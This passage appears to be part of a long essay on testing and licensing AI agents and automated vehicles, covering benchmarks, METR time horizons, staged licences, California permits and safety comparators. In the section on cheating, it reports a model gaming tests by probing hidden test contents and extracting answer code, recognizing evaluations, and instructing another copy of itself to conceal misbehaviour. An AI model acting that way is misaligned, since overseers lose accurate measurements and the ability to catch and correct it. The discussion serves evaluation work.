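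GPT-5.5, running in OpenAI's program Codex, had the best result in the paper, fully completing 24.0% of the tasks. On the easiest of three tiers it completed 38.1%, with an average score of 64.7 out of 100. On the hardest it completed none, with an average of 11.2. An average of 64.7 would pass many examinations, but a set of accounts that is 65% right may be useless until someone finds the errors. GPT-5.5 in Codex had scored 82% on Terminal-Bench, an established test of command-line work, but it completed only 23.3% of the tasks in the most comparable part of the new benchmark.

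A person who passes an examination later does the work, but an agent consists of a model and the software that gives it tools and instructions, and that software can affect the result. In the same paper, GPT-5.4 completed 7.2% of the tasks when it ran in Codex and 20.5% when it ran in another program, OpenClaw. Sun and colleagues found that the choice of model generally mattered about three times as much as the choice of program, at least among well-engineered programs. Still, an office buying an agent can't assume that the model's test results apply to that product.

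OpenAI and Anthropic have released stronger models since then, so these scores are probably too low for late 2026. But a newer benchmark, GDPx, shows a similar pattern. According to Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check*, the research firm SemiAnalysis released it on 2 November, and the best model completed 12% of the work. In one finance task, the model has to search about 2,000 files for facts about the purchase of a snack company, whereas GDPval puts everything the model needs in the prompt, as an examination paper does. Nearly every model scored zero in finance and in law, although older models had beaten the average human candidate on finance examinations. The zeros would be easier to interpret if we also had scores from junior associates working to the same eight-hour limit.

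Agents' results inside OpenAI also vary by type of work. TechRadar reports that between August and October they succeeded at 69% of communication tasks, 58% of analytical tasks and 43% of tasks that involved building research infrastructure. Understanding AI's *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities* compares such differences to a problem in robotics. A robot can learn to walk in a simulation because a floor doesn't react to it in complicated ways, but the same method works badly for hammering a nail, where small errors in the simulated forces matter. Programming and mathematics are more like walking, while much office work is like hammering because suppliers and colleagues, unlike examination questions, react to what the agent does.

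So examination scores have been a poor guide to how much professional work a model can do. They may still help to rank models, because a model that can't pass a bookkeeping examination is unlikely to be a good bookkeeper. But a pass isn't good evidence that a model can do the job, because the examiner's assumption supports that inference only when the candidate is a person.

### Measuring agents by human working time

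METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reports results in a unit that managers understand, the time a task would take a human expert. It estimates this time for each of its tasks, which are mainly in software. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR then fits a curve that predicts an agent's chance of success from the length of the task. The agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success. The horizon measures task difficulty, so an agent with a 16-hour horizon may finish a 16-hour task in much less time.

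In May 2026, METR put the 50% horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more and its 80% horizon at about three hours. The two figures come from the same curve, and they can be used to estimate what happens when a delegator demands more. If h is the 50% horizon, t is the length of a task and p is the chance of success, the curve has the form

ln(p / (1 − p)) = b × log₂(h / t)

where b measures how quickly success improves as tasks get shorter. With h at 16 hours, p = 0.8 at three hours gives 1.386 = b × 2.415, so b is about 0.574. Each halving of the task length therefore multiplies the odds of success by about 1.8. A success rate of 99% means odds of 99 to 1, which take eight halvings, and eight halvings of 16 hours leave less than four minutes.

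| Success rate demanded | Length of task for a human expert |
|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours |
| 80% | 3 hours |
| 90% | 68 minutes |
| 95% | 27 minutes |
| 99% | Just under 4 minutes |

Only the first two rows rest on METR's estimates. The others are extrapolations, and the last is very rough. Naam puts the model's 80% horizon at four hours, which would change the last row to about ten minutes. Even so, the table shows why the same agent can look like a senior engineer to one person and a slow trainee to another. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the commentator Gary Marcus objects that a graph with a 50% bar does not address reliable performance, and that there are no data for 95% or 99%. Such data would be hard to collect, because if two tasks in a hundred contain a mistake that makes correct solutions fail, even a perfect agent scores only 98%.

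A model can improve at one level of reliability without improving at another. Claude Opus 4.5 had a record 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes when METR first measured it. Its 80% horizon was 27 minutes, which The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* describes as about the same as for older models. An office that needs four correct results out of five would have gained little from the new model.

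The estimates are also imprecise. Lee (2026) notes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 had a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks, so few remained that could show the limit of its ability. The estimates depend on the choice of tasks too. When METR (2026) changed its set of tasks in January, the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, and the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%.

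METR updated the measure again on 20 November, in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' post *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) relays a report that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. METR also added tasks that require judgement, and the models did worse on these. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff didn't consider any of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

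These results matter for delegation because METR's original tasks were unlike most jobs. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's own list of the differences. A program can mark every task, the agent doesn't have to deal with other agents, and a single mistake has severe consequences in only a few tasks. Handling a forged invoice differs in all three respects. There may be no agreed answer when the invoice arrives, someone is trying to deceive the agent, and one mistake can cost £4,900.

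Naam's estimates suggest how far the benchmark may be from real work. He calculates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting in the agents' favour for unclear instructions and faulty tools. The horizons he extrapolates from benchmark scores are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. Part of the gap arises because METR's times are for a skilled programmer who is new to the problem, and a specialist might be up to ten times faster. If that explains a factor of ten, a factor of three or four remains. It could reflect messier work, but also the choice of tasks, since researchers presumably don't record the trivial things they ask an agent to do.

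### Candidates that cheat or recognize the test

In June, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and could not settle on a time horizon because the model cheated so often. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. In one case, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to find out what was in the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that revealed the expected answer.

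| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR doesn't regard any of these as a robust measurement. Its standard practice is to count cheating as failure, which suits a delegator who wants to know how often the agent will do the job within its mandate. But this can underestimate the agent's ability, because an agent that cheated on a task might have been able to solve it honestly. Discarding the attempts, as an examiner voids a cheat's paper, left METR without data on several of the long tasks that reveal most about the horizon. Counting cheating as success measures how good the model is at getting a program to accept its work. That ability should worry an office, because an agent that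 can satisfy a checking program without doing the task could also get past the office's own checks.

A human candidate who smuggles notes into an examination loses the licence even if she knew the answers, because examiners take cheating as evidence about her character. It is less clear what cheating shows about a model, since METR notes that prompts and the exact wording of tasks can affect how often a model cheats. A model that cheats on a test might therefore behave well at work, or it might get around its instructions there too.

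A more awkward problem is that a machine may behave well only during the test. Even software without intelligence can do this. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected laboratory emissions tests and turned the pollution controls fully on. On the road, the same cars emitted far more nitrogen oxides. Engineers wrote that deception into the software, but a language model may learn to distinguish tests from real work during training without anyone intending it.

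METR observed that GPT-5.6 Sol showed substantial awareness of its situation and reasoned about the evaluation environment. The model therefore had the information it would need to behave differently elsewhere, though this doesn't prove that it would have. OpenAI had also told METR about incidents during its own use of the model, including attempts by the model to instruct another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour.

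Test results can be badly distorted even if an agent recognizes only some of the tests. Suppose an agent exceeds its mandate in 5% of ordinary cases but never when it recognizes a test, and it recognizes 80% of tests. The office will measure a violation rate of about 1%. The agent has about a 61% chance of getting through 50 trials without a violation, compared with 8% if it never recognized a test. More trials of the same kind would make the office more confident in the 1% figure without correcting it.

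Employees can also behave differently when they recognize a test, which is why shops send inspectors disguised as customers. The office could mix its planted invoices into the ordinary post, in the same format and at the same rate as real ones, and compare how the agent behaves there and in an obvious test. If the results differ, the office should rely on the disguised test. If they agree, recognition probably isn't distorting the results much, though the agent may have recognized both tests.

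METR found it reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour was so visible, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse tendencies. If future models misbehaved much less, METR might worry more, since they could have learned to avoid detection. A clean record can count in a model's favour, as it does for a doctor, only if somebody checks that the methods for catching misbehaviour still work. METR says that outsiders can't do this through ordinary testing before release, because it requires deep access to the company's internal systems. METR also did its evaluation under an agreement that required OpenAI to approve the published post, an arrangement it says is not robust formal oversight.

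### What a driving test for machines could do

Despite these problems, there are good reasons to give machines tests like the ones people take. Pfotenhauer, Wentland and colleagues (2026), in *Driver's licenses for autonomous systems*, suggest that familiar routines such as driving examinations may build trust better than technical checklists. Most adults have taken a driving test or know someone who has. If a car fails to give way to a pedestrian, a city councillor can see what went wrong and argue about whether the car should have a licence, which hardly anyone could do from a 400-page document on sensor tolerances. A driving test also examines the whole car doing the whole job, so it may reveal a fault that tests of separate parts would miss.

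Henry Liu, an engineer at the University of Michigan, has developed a two-part driving test for automated vehicles. The first part resembles a human driving test and checks basic competence in set situations, such as another car cutting in. The second exposes the vehicle to large amounts of realistic traffic, much of it simulated, to estimate how often it would crash. This provides evidence about some of what an examiner would take for granted in a person, but the estimate still depends on how realistic the simulated traffic is.

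The Defense Science Board proposed borrowing another part of the human system, the service record, by giving each machine a training history. An officer who received the machine could look up what it had practised, in what conditions, and how well it had done. In one respect this works better for machines than for people, because a thousand identical copies can share one record. A mistake by one copy reveals something about all of them, whereas one doctor's mistake reveals little about other doctors. But only part of the record applies to a new version of the software, as with a count of trials.

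Pfotenhauer and colleagues' claim is about trust, which can rise whether or not the machine works well. A test reassures people if passing makes them more willing to rely on the machine, and it predicts performance if machines that pass do better work than machines that fail. A 40-minute drive by a driverless car could be very reassuring and, for the reasons above, not very predictive. That combination is dangerous, especially since participants in He and colleagues' experiment trusted the agent's flawed plans about as much as its sound ones. A test that predicts performance but doesn't reassure people also does harm, because they may refuse to use a safe machine if they can't understand the evidence that it is safe. Liu's design could in principle both reassure people and predict performance, as long as nobody treats a pass in the first part as a substitute for the second.

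It is easier to check whether a test predicts performance for machines than for doctors. A medical board doesn't let candidates practise after they fail, so it never learns how they would have done. An office can let every agent do the work, including those that failed, without letting any of them pay a bill. Jabbour and colleagues call this a shadowing study, in which evaluators see what the system would do but nobody acts on it. Suppose ten agents take the bookkeeping examination, six pass, and all ten then process last month's invoices in this way. If the six make mistakes on 2% of invoices and the other four on 9%, the examination is a useful filter for agents of this kind. If both groups make mistakes on 5%, the examination result gives the office no reason to choose one agent over another.

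## Licences granted in stages and for limited conditions

If the agent does well in a month of shadowing, the office has some reason to let it pay routine invoices, but not much reason to let it change a supplier's bank details. The office can allow the first now and consider the second when it knows more, as it did with the clerk when a colleague countersigned her early payments. Several proposals formalise this practice for machines. An authority permits certain work in certain conditions and extends the permission as evidence comes in.

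### A licence that grows with the evidence

Tate and colleagues call their version evidence-based licensure. The authority licenses a machine for a set of missions, in a set of environments, with a stated way of working with people. It has to be confident that an autonomous machine will carry out commands, as ordinary equipment must, and that it will also generate sensible commands for itself.

The developer supports its application with dependability cases. A dependability case has an explicit claim about how the system will behave, evidence for the claim, and an argument that connects them. For a drone, the claim might be that it won't hit obstacles in the stated conditions. That claim depends on narrower ones, for example that the drone can detect buildings as it flies. The evidence can include test results, proofs and facts about how the developer built the drone.

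The argument is easy to skip. Suppose the office claims that its agent won't pay forged invoices, and its evidence is that the agent caught all 60 forgeries that staff planted in the post. The formula for trials without a failure rules out a miss rate above about 5% for forgeries of that kind. The office still has to argue that real forgeries will be of that kind. If one employee wrote all 60 in an afternoon, that argument is weak, and an assessor can see that this is where the case falls short.

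Testers collect evidence by comparing the machine's behaviour with an independent model of good behaviour, which Tate and colleagues call a normative oracle. It consists of something like an answer key, a grader and a score. Testers don't have to know the right answer in advance. For example, choosing a path through rough terrain is hard, but it is easy to tell afterwards that a vehicle got stuck. Similarly, the office may not know how to treat a strange letter when it arrives, but a month later the office will probably know whether the supplier was paid.

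The model has to stay independent of the machine. Tate and colleagues describe a bug in the Boeing 787's ADS-B system, which broadcasts the aircraft's position. Developers built their check for misaligned data packets into the software that repaired those packets. They set no standard for the repair software and didn't monitor it during testing, so they never learned how often packets were misaligned or how long the repairs took. If the office gives its agent the duplicate-invoice check to use on its own work, the office will need another way to count duplicates.

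In the example of the reconnaissance drone, the authority first licenses flights in light winds over flat ground. It then licenses either heavier winds or obstructed terrain, but not both together, and finally general operations. The middle step excludes the combination because conditions that are safe separately can be dangerous together. Suppose light winds push the drone up to 2 metres off course, heavy winds push it up to 10, and the nearest tree is 5 metres from its path. Over flat ground, the 10-metre error is harmless because there is nothing to hit. Among trees, the drone has at least 3 metres to spare in light wind but can crash in heavy wind. Even excellent evidence for both middle licences may therefore not support the last one, which needs its own tests.

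The first licence is worth having only if the drone is useful within its restrictions. A unit in a desert with little wind might want a drone that can fly only in light winds, and its flights would provide evidence for a wider licence. The authority can also start with close human control and license more independent modes later.

Tate and colleagues' proposal depends on conclusions about situations that nobody tested. *Assured Dependability for Autonomous Systems* (Tate, 2019) argues that such conclusions are justified if testers examine the machine's reasoning as well as its results. For example, a drone that hits a tree may have failed to see it, failed to recognize it as a tree, failed to understand that trees are solid, or planned the wrong path around it. It may even have hit the tree on purpose to avoid something worse. In Tate's view, a certifier can be confident about new situations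 if the machine consistently acts for the right reasons. This seems right, but testers have to be able to see the reasons. That is feasible for a drone with separate modules for vision and planning, but much harder for an agent built on a language model, whose explanations may not match what produced its decision.

### Approving a vehicle together with its conditions

London and Danks model their procedure on drug approval. Doctors often don't know exactly when or why a new drug works, or which features of a patient affect the result. Engineers are in a similar position with automated vehicles. A regulator can still approve a drug by observing it in progressively less controlled conditions.

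The regulator approves an "ensemble", which includes the hardware, the software, and a description of where the vehicle will work, what it can be expected to meet there and how it should behave. If the owner of the fixed-route delivery truck wants it to deliver to any address in a city, London and Danks treat it as part of a different ensemble, which needs its own evaluation even if the hardware and software are unchanged.

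This also suits the office's agent, which did not come from the vendor as a finished product. Its ensemble includes the model, the program that runs it, the permissions on its login and the post the office receives. The program alone can make a large difference, as GPT-5.4's results showed. The ensemble can also change without an update, for example if the office takes over a firm in Brazil and invoices start arriving in Portuguese. A vendor's certificate could cover the model and the program, but the office would have to supply evidence about the permissions and the post.

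| Stage | Where the vehicle runs | What testers want to learn | When the stage ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | Simulations and closed tracks | Where it fails, and in which conditions it can work | The developer thinks it can handle the situations it is likely to meet |
| Transitional | Public roads, easy conditions first, with close monitoring | Whether it handles the expected situations, and which unexpected ones occur | The developer and the regulator agree that it can operate independently in a stated area |
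| Confirmatory | Ordinary traffic, with engineers supervising at first | How reliable it is over a long period | No fixed point, since monitoring continues |

The regulator could block sales of a vehicle until it met safety benchmarks and demand changes to vehicles it had already approved. A regulator testing brakes needs to know only whether they passed, but London and Danks think a regulator testing automated vehicles also needs to know how they passed, in enough detail to judge where else the vehicles are likely to work.

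London and Danks accept one ethical objection to the comparison with drugs. Patients can consent to a clinical trial, but other drivers don't consent to sharing the road with a vehicle that is still being tested. They reply that some learning on public roads is unavoidable, and that a regulator could at least stop a trial that went badly. This is a good argument for having a regulator, but the other drivers still haven't consented.

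Another weakness of the comparison is that a drug is the same molecule five years after its approval, but a developer may revise a vehicle's software every month. One version of the software could be in the last stage while the next is still in the first.

### Turning a human licence into a list of tests

Fisher and colleagues treat certification as an independent body's decision on whether a system complies with regulations. To work out what that body should test, they start from the licence a person needs for the same work and go through four questions.

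The first question is what the human licence tests. A written examination works for pilots because they can't memorize everything and have to reason about flying to answer the questions. Software could memorize the answers without being able to use them, so the certifier should put it in situations where it needs the knowledge. The second is what examiners take for granted in a human pilot. They don't test whether she knows that passengers need time to fasten their seat belts, or whether she would notice that a wing had come off. The third is which laws apply and when it would be right to break them. The last is what kind of user the equipment is designed for, since cockpits are built for human hands and reaction times.

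The list can also be shorter than the one for humans. An autopilot that works only at cruising altitude doesn't need to show that it can land. Fisher and colleagues would also drop checks for personality traits such as impulsiveness or a big ego. That was reasonable for the software of 2020, but an agent built on a language model may be swayed by a pleading letter, so the office would have to test for this, much as it would consider a clerk's temperament.

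Their framework divides a machine's decisions into three layers, and the certifier can use different methods for each. Reactions keep an aircraft level, rules determine who has right of way, and principles apply when the rules are not enough. For example, if a drone is about to crash and can avoid a town only by crossing a forbidden boundary into empty land, it should warn air traffic control and cross the boundary. An authority could perhaps approve a machine to follow rules and require it to refer every exceptional case to a person, provided the machine can recognise such cases.

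Fisher and colleagues also point out that a safety requirement means little unless the regulator states how busy the system will be. An automated air traffic controller could keep all planes apart by grounding them. The office's agent could likewise avoid paying forged invoices by paying none at all, so its licence should require it to pay valid invoices on time.

### Readiness and trust on separate scales

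Space agencies grade new technology in stages. NASA developed its technology readiness levels in the 1970s, and the scale now runs from 1, for a basic idea, to 9, for technology that has worked on real missions. In *Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels*, Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues (2022) adapted the levels for autonomous spacecraft, using two nine-level scales, one for readiness and one for trust. Their group came from a partnership between the US Space Force, NASA and the National Reconnaissance Office, which operates American spy satellites.

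In their example, a company wants a neural network to steer one satellite as it docks with another. At level 2, the satellite is a single point in a simplified simulation. At level 5, operators work with a prototype on ground equipment that imitates a spacecraft. At level 7, the real satellite is in orbit, but it practises docking with a target simulated by a computer on the ground, so it can't hit anything.

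The trust scale records who finds the system's performance acceptable and understandable. At the first two levels, only the designer has to find it so, then a tester, and from level 5 an operator. At level 8, the operator must also have seen the system in conditions known to cause errors. Level 9 requires acceptance by the whole community of operators, which seems to let a single operator block a system from reaching that level. According to the paper, the criteria need more research.

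Rating trust and readiness on separate scales lets a reviewer spot a mismatch. Operators may be overconfident in a system that isn't ready, or switch off one that is ready because they don't trust it. An experiment by He and colleagues showed that acceptance is poor evidence that a system works, so a high trust level shouldn't make up for a low readiness level. Trust is better used as a further condition, because an operator who doesn't understand a sound system can still misuse it. Both levels inform people who fund or buy technology, but neither is a licence, which someone else has to grant.

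### When the machine changes after approval

A licence covers the machine as the authority examined it. Tate and colleagues note that a developer who changes the design also has to get the changed system licensed. They suggest repeating the old tests, either on a schedule or after particular events, to check that nothing has got worse. The new licence might be wider or narrower than the old one, and if it is narrower, the owner might be able to restore the earlier version.

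A machine that learns during use can change without any update, and each copy may change differently. A thousand initially identical drones could each need a separate licence renewal. The developer can avoid this by collecting their data centrally and releasing one new version at a time, though each drone then adapts more slowly to local conditions. Tate and colleagues concluded in 2016 that existing methods were not good enough to support the use of autonomous systems that learn. The office's agent is a mild example if it stores notes about suppliers and consults them later.

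Renewal can also take too long. If the vendor replaces the model every two months and the three-week trial of 299 invoices restarts each time, the agent is on probation for more than a third of the year. A trial long enough to rule out a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 would not finish before the next replacement.

Comparing the two versions is quicker. The office can run both on the same old invoices and look at where their decisions differ. Whenever the new version is wrong, either the old version was wrong too or the two disagree, so

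new failure rate ≤ old failure rate + rate of disagreement

Suppose the old version fails on at most 1% of invoices of this kind, and the two versions disagree on 15 of 3,000 invoices, or 0.5%. If that sample is representative, the new version fails on at most 1.5%. Staff can examine the 15 disagreements without working out the right answer for the other 2,985. If the new version was right on all 15, the limit returns to about 1%. The comparison doesn't cover new powers or kinds of invoice that the old post didn't contain. If the new version can open web links and the old one couldn't, the office needs new tests.

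London and Danks want the regulator to evaluate an ensemble whenever any feature of it changes. Taken literally, this would require a new evaluation after correcting a spelling mistake in the agent's instructions. Somebody has to decide which changes are minor, and the developer has an interest in calling them minor. A workable rule might be to run the comparison after every change, and the full tests if the versions disagree too often or the agent has gained a tool, a permission or a new kind of work.

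### When nobody can list the tasks

The drone only has to fly reconnaissance missions. A general-purpose agent might pay a bill, translate a contract and answer a complaint, and nobody can list in advance everything it may do. A doctor's licence covers medicine in general because certain abilities usually go together in people, but an authority can't yet assume that they go together in an agent.

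One reply is to license the agent for each task separately and forbid all others. This works reasonably well where software can enforce the boundary, for example by withholding the login for payments. But it removes much of the reason to buy a general-purpose agent, which is partly to avoid listing its tasks in advance.

Licensing an agent for two tasks separately also doesn't necessarily make it safe to let it do both. Suppose one agent reads suppliers' emails and another pays only the bills a person has selected. The first may come across a forger's instructions but can do little about them without access to money, while the second has that access but is hard for the forger to reach. A single agent that does both jobs can read the instructions and follow them. The same problem arises in the example of the drone with wind and trees. Ten tasks make 45 pairs to consider, as well as larger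 combinations.

The office could instead define the licence by what the agent has the power to do, without listing tasks. It might let the agent do anything that costs less than £500 and that staff can undo within a day. Limits on the agent's access would then restrict the damage from each action, whatever the task. The office would still need to limit the total cost of the agent's actions, and access controls can't check for some harms that have no price, such as an insulting reply to a supplier.

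### When the evidence comes from the developer

All these procedures rely heavily on the developer's own tests. A developer who tries twenty versions and submits the one that passed can mislead an authority without falsifying anything. London and Danks would let the regulator demand all the data from design, development and testing, which would reveal the other nineteen versions. In return, the regulator would have to keep the developer's secrets.

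They also hope that a regulator would learn from each application and eventually design its own simulations and road tests. It could then pass on lessons that competing developers would never tell each other. But they acknowledge that the developers might gain too much influence over the regulator.

Independent testers are another option, but they may still depend on the developer. METR's agreement with OpenAI, for example, gave the company approval over what METR published. A tester whom the developer chooses and pays also has a reason to be lenient. The regulator could choose the tester and charge the developer, which would reduce the conflict of interest but not solve the problem of access. Even a good test becomes less useful once developers know what it contains, so somebody has to keep paying for new ones. The tests may also be wrong, and Tate and colleagues warn that the simulator,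 the standards of good behaviour and the dependability cases all need checking too.

### California's permits

California already grants permits for automated vehicles in stages. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) finalized new rules on 28 April 2026, and Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) explains that they include vehicles over 10,000 pounds for the first time. A company first tests with a safety driver, then without one, and only then applies to deploy its vehicles commercially. According to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, the company must complete 50,000 test miles in each phase for light vehicles and 500,000 for heavy ones. It must also prepare a safety case (a dependability case about safety) covering hardware, software and operations.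 The company can't deploy the vehicles on public roads until the DMV approves its application.

The mileage requirement is weak evidence by itself. By Kalra and Paddock's method, a company that drove 50,000 miles without an injury could conclude with 95% confidence only that its injury rate was no more than about 80 times the human rate. After 500,000 miles without an injury, that limit would fall to about eight times. Driving these miles can reveal gross faults and unexpected situations, but the safety case has to provide most of the justification.

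The permit remains open to review. FreightWaves' *Autonomous truck gold rush or California dreaming?* reports that when police send a company a notice of a traffic violation, it has 72 hours to inform the DMV, or 24 if the violation put others in clear or potential danger. Land Line's *California DMVs adopt new AV rules* adds that the DMV can respond to a fault with targeted restrictions on a company's operations instead of revoking its whole permit. Robotaxi companies must also meet separate requirements set by the state's Public Utilities Commission, and the new rules don't change those.

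*California's first self-driving trucks are already testing* (Popa, 2026) reports that by August, Aurora and Kodiak had the first permits to test self-driving trucks in California. Days earlier, the Teamsters, a union that represents truck drivers, had sued to have the rules repealed. Stricter rules are also under discussion, including a state senator's bill to limit how many vehicles one remote operator may monitor (CBS News, *Driverless cars in California can now get traffic tickets*).

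At least 26 other US states have less prescriptive rules than California, according to FreightWaves. The process for approving a vehicle also differs from the process for approving its driving. The law review article *Regulating Robotaxis* explains that American manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, whereas European authorities check compliance before vehicles go on sale. It adds that people often overstate the difference between the two systems.

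Staged approval takes time. Ten trucks that each cover 100,000 miles a year need a year to complete both phases, six months for each. London and Danks accept that their system would slow development, but think the gain in safety would probably justify the delay. They also argue that the system would protect careful developers, because accidents involving cheap, unreliable vehicles might make the public distrust all of them.

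A mileage requirement also favours large companies. If a test mile costs $5, a million miles cost $5 million, which is $1,000 per truck for a company that goes on to run 5,000 trucks and $250,000 per truck for one that runs 20. This may not matter much at first in robotaxis, since *Regulating Robotaxis* reports that the major companies have each spent billions on engineering and testing, and already predicts a concentrated market because of costs like these. Approval would become a bigger obstacle if every new city or software change needed its own million miles. A regulator could lower the cost by accepting evidence from other places, as California partly does. According to FreightWaves, only 100,000 of the 500,000 miles required for trucks have to be driven in the state.

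### Licences for AI agents

Evidence-based licensure, London and Danks's regulator, and the framework from Fisher and colleagues are still proposals, although parts of them resemble existing practice. Tate notes that some American defence bodies concerned with weapons and software safety already work much like certifying authorities, but that their work is poorly integrated with other testing.

Licences for AI agents are at an earlier stage. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, suggest that markets may need "a digital analog of occupational licensing", with special training for agents working in fields such as law, finance or critical infrastructure. An authority might also confine agents to approved platforms, where it could monitor them. Hadfield and Koh don't set out a procedure, and they leave open whether public or private bodies should issue the licences, how the requirements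 should change as agents improve, and whether some agents are too dangerous to license at all.

A requirement for special training would be easy to check, but like any licence based on attendance, it would not prove competence. Medical boards require years of medical school partly because they know how its graduates usually perform. No comparable record exists for methods of training agents, so the authority would also need to test the trained agents. Hadfield and Koh expect governments to want minimum standards for both training and testing.

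An authority must also be able to take a licence away, which requires knowing which agent held it. A vendor could sell the same agent under a new name, whereas a struck-off doctor can't easily take on a new identity. Hadfield and Koh point out that agents lack the identity and registration systems that people and firms have. Even with a register, the authority would have to decide how long to keep a fault on record. If an agent breaks a contract by accident and the vendor corrects the cause, a permanent ban would exclude a product that no longer has the fault. If the authority deletes the record too soon, the next customer can't consult it.

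The office can meanwhile write a licence for its own agent. The one below is a reasonable first attempt.

| Permission | Evidence needed first | What reopens the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Propose payments to the finance manager | A trial on last year's invoices | A new model, program or tool |
| Pay approved suppliers up to £500 | 299 correct proposals in a row, and 60 planted forgeries caught | The same, or any payment to a forger |
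| Pay approved suppliers up to £5,000 | Shadowing on large invoices, with forgeries designed for them | The same, or a new kind of supplier |

Three months of perfect £500 payments would count for less in the last row than the office might expect, because a forger has more to gain from a £4,900 invoice and will probably take more trouble over it. The small payments are a bit like the drone's flights over flat ground.

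## How well a machine must perform compared with a person

The office's draft licence requires 299 correct proposals in a row, but the office never checked whether its clerk could manage that. A clerk who makes one mistake in 200 would fail this trial 78% of the time. To decide whether the requirement is fair, the office needs a comparator, meaning the person, machine or fixed rate it judges the agent against. Driving has by far the best data for such comparisons, so most of the debate is about cars.

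### Five places to set the pass mark

Suppose people drive 90% of miles carefully and crash three times per million of those miles. They drive the other 10% drunk, tired or looking at a phone, and crash 15 times per million. (These figures are invented.) Their average rate is 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 15 = 4.2 crashes per million miles. A company offers a driverless car that crashes four times per million miles.

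| Pass mark | Most crashes allowed per million miles | Does the car pass? |
|---|---|---|
| As good as the average driver | 4.2 | Yes |
| As good as a careful and competent driver | 3 | No |
| Clearly better than people, say half the average rate | 2.1 | No |
| A fixed maximum rate of harm | Whatever the authority sets | Depends on the figure |
| Better than the available alternative | 15 if it replaces a drunk driver, 3 if it replaces a careful one | Sometimes |

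The argument for using the average driver as the standard is that there would be fewer crashes if the self-driving car replaced all kinds of driving equally. But a careful driver who switched to it would raise her own risk by a third. The argument for using the careful driver is that we already hold individuals to that standard, and a driver can't avoid a fine because other people drive drunk. Requiring clearly better performance leaves room for errors in the estimate and for dangers that don't show up in an average.

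A fixed maximum crash rate has the advantage of not depending on human crash rates, which vary a lot between places. On the kinds of street its cars use, Waymo estimates that human drivers have 1.95 crashes with a reported injury per million miles in Phoenix and 6.71 in San Francisco. A car that had three such crashes per million miles in both cities would be much safer than human drivers in San Francisco but much more dangerous than those in Phoenix.

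The standard a machine must meet also depends on what would happen without it. *Regulating Robotaxis* expects driverless taxis to compete with walking, cycling and public transport as well as with private cars. A robotaxi that replaces a bus ride may add risk even if it drives better than any person. Waymo argues that its cars could increase crashes overall only by raising total mileage by more than 80%, which it considers unrealistic. This understates the company's case for trips that people would otherwise have driven, because at an 80% lower crash rate those trips would have to become five times as long to cause as many crashes. But human drivers' crash rate is the wrong comparison for trips that people would otherwise have walked.

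### Careful and competent in British law

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses two of these comparators. It requires the Secretary of State for Transport to write safety principles that aim for automated vehicles to have a level of safety "equivalent to, or higher than, that of careful and competent human ...". The principles must also aim to make British roads safer than they would be without the vehicles, which is close to the comparator in the last row of the table.

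The government published draft principles for automated vehicles in June 2026. The consultation document, the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), explains that the Law Commissions, which advise on law reform, had earlier proposed three possible standards: as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, or safer than the average driver. Everyone who responded agreed that the vehicles should be safer than human drivers in general, but they disagreed about how much safer. The draft requires the vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent drivers. The department rejected a higher standard because nobody had defined one, because draft international rules also use careful and competent drivers as the standard, and because it expected a stricter test to delay vehicles that would make roads safer.

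The ten draft principles describe behaviour, such as anticipating hazards, adapting to the weather and staying within the vehicle's operating limits, but contain no numerical target. The department doubts that small British deployments will soon produce enough data to support one, and notes that crash figures are available only after a vehicle is on the road. It assumes that if each vehicle behaves like a careful and competent driver, the fleet will be as safe as such drivers.

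A driving examiner makes a similar assumption. A car could signal, give way and keep its distance perfectly for a week of tests and still have a fault that no human driver has. The draft does address another difficulty by saying that any comparison with people should use unimpaired, undistracted and law-abiding drivers in comparable places.

According to the British Insurance Brokers' Association (BIBA, 2026), the consultation was to stay open until 9 September, and the government plans to lay the final principles before Parliament in 2027.

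### The crash record so far

The best independent comparison comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a preprint that no journal has reviewed yet, compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin from 2021 to 2024. The driverless cars had 64 crashes that a person would probably have reported to the police, in about 50 million miles. Human drivers had 900,509 police-reported crashes in about 222 billion miles, according to Collision Repair Mag.

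Waymo's own data are more recent and cover more miles. The company does the analysis itself, but its method follows peer-reviewed papers by its staff, and anyone can download the crash list and repeat the calculation.

| Source | Driverless miles | Outcome | Waymo's rate per million miles | Human rate | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
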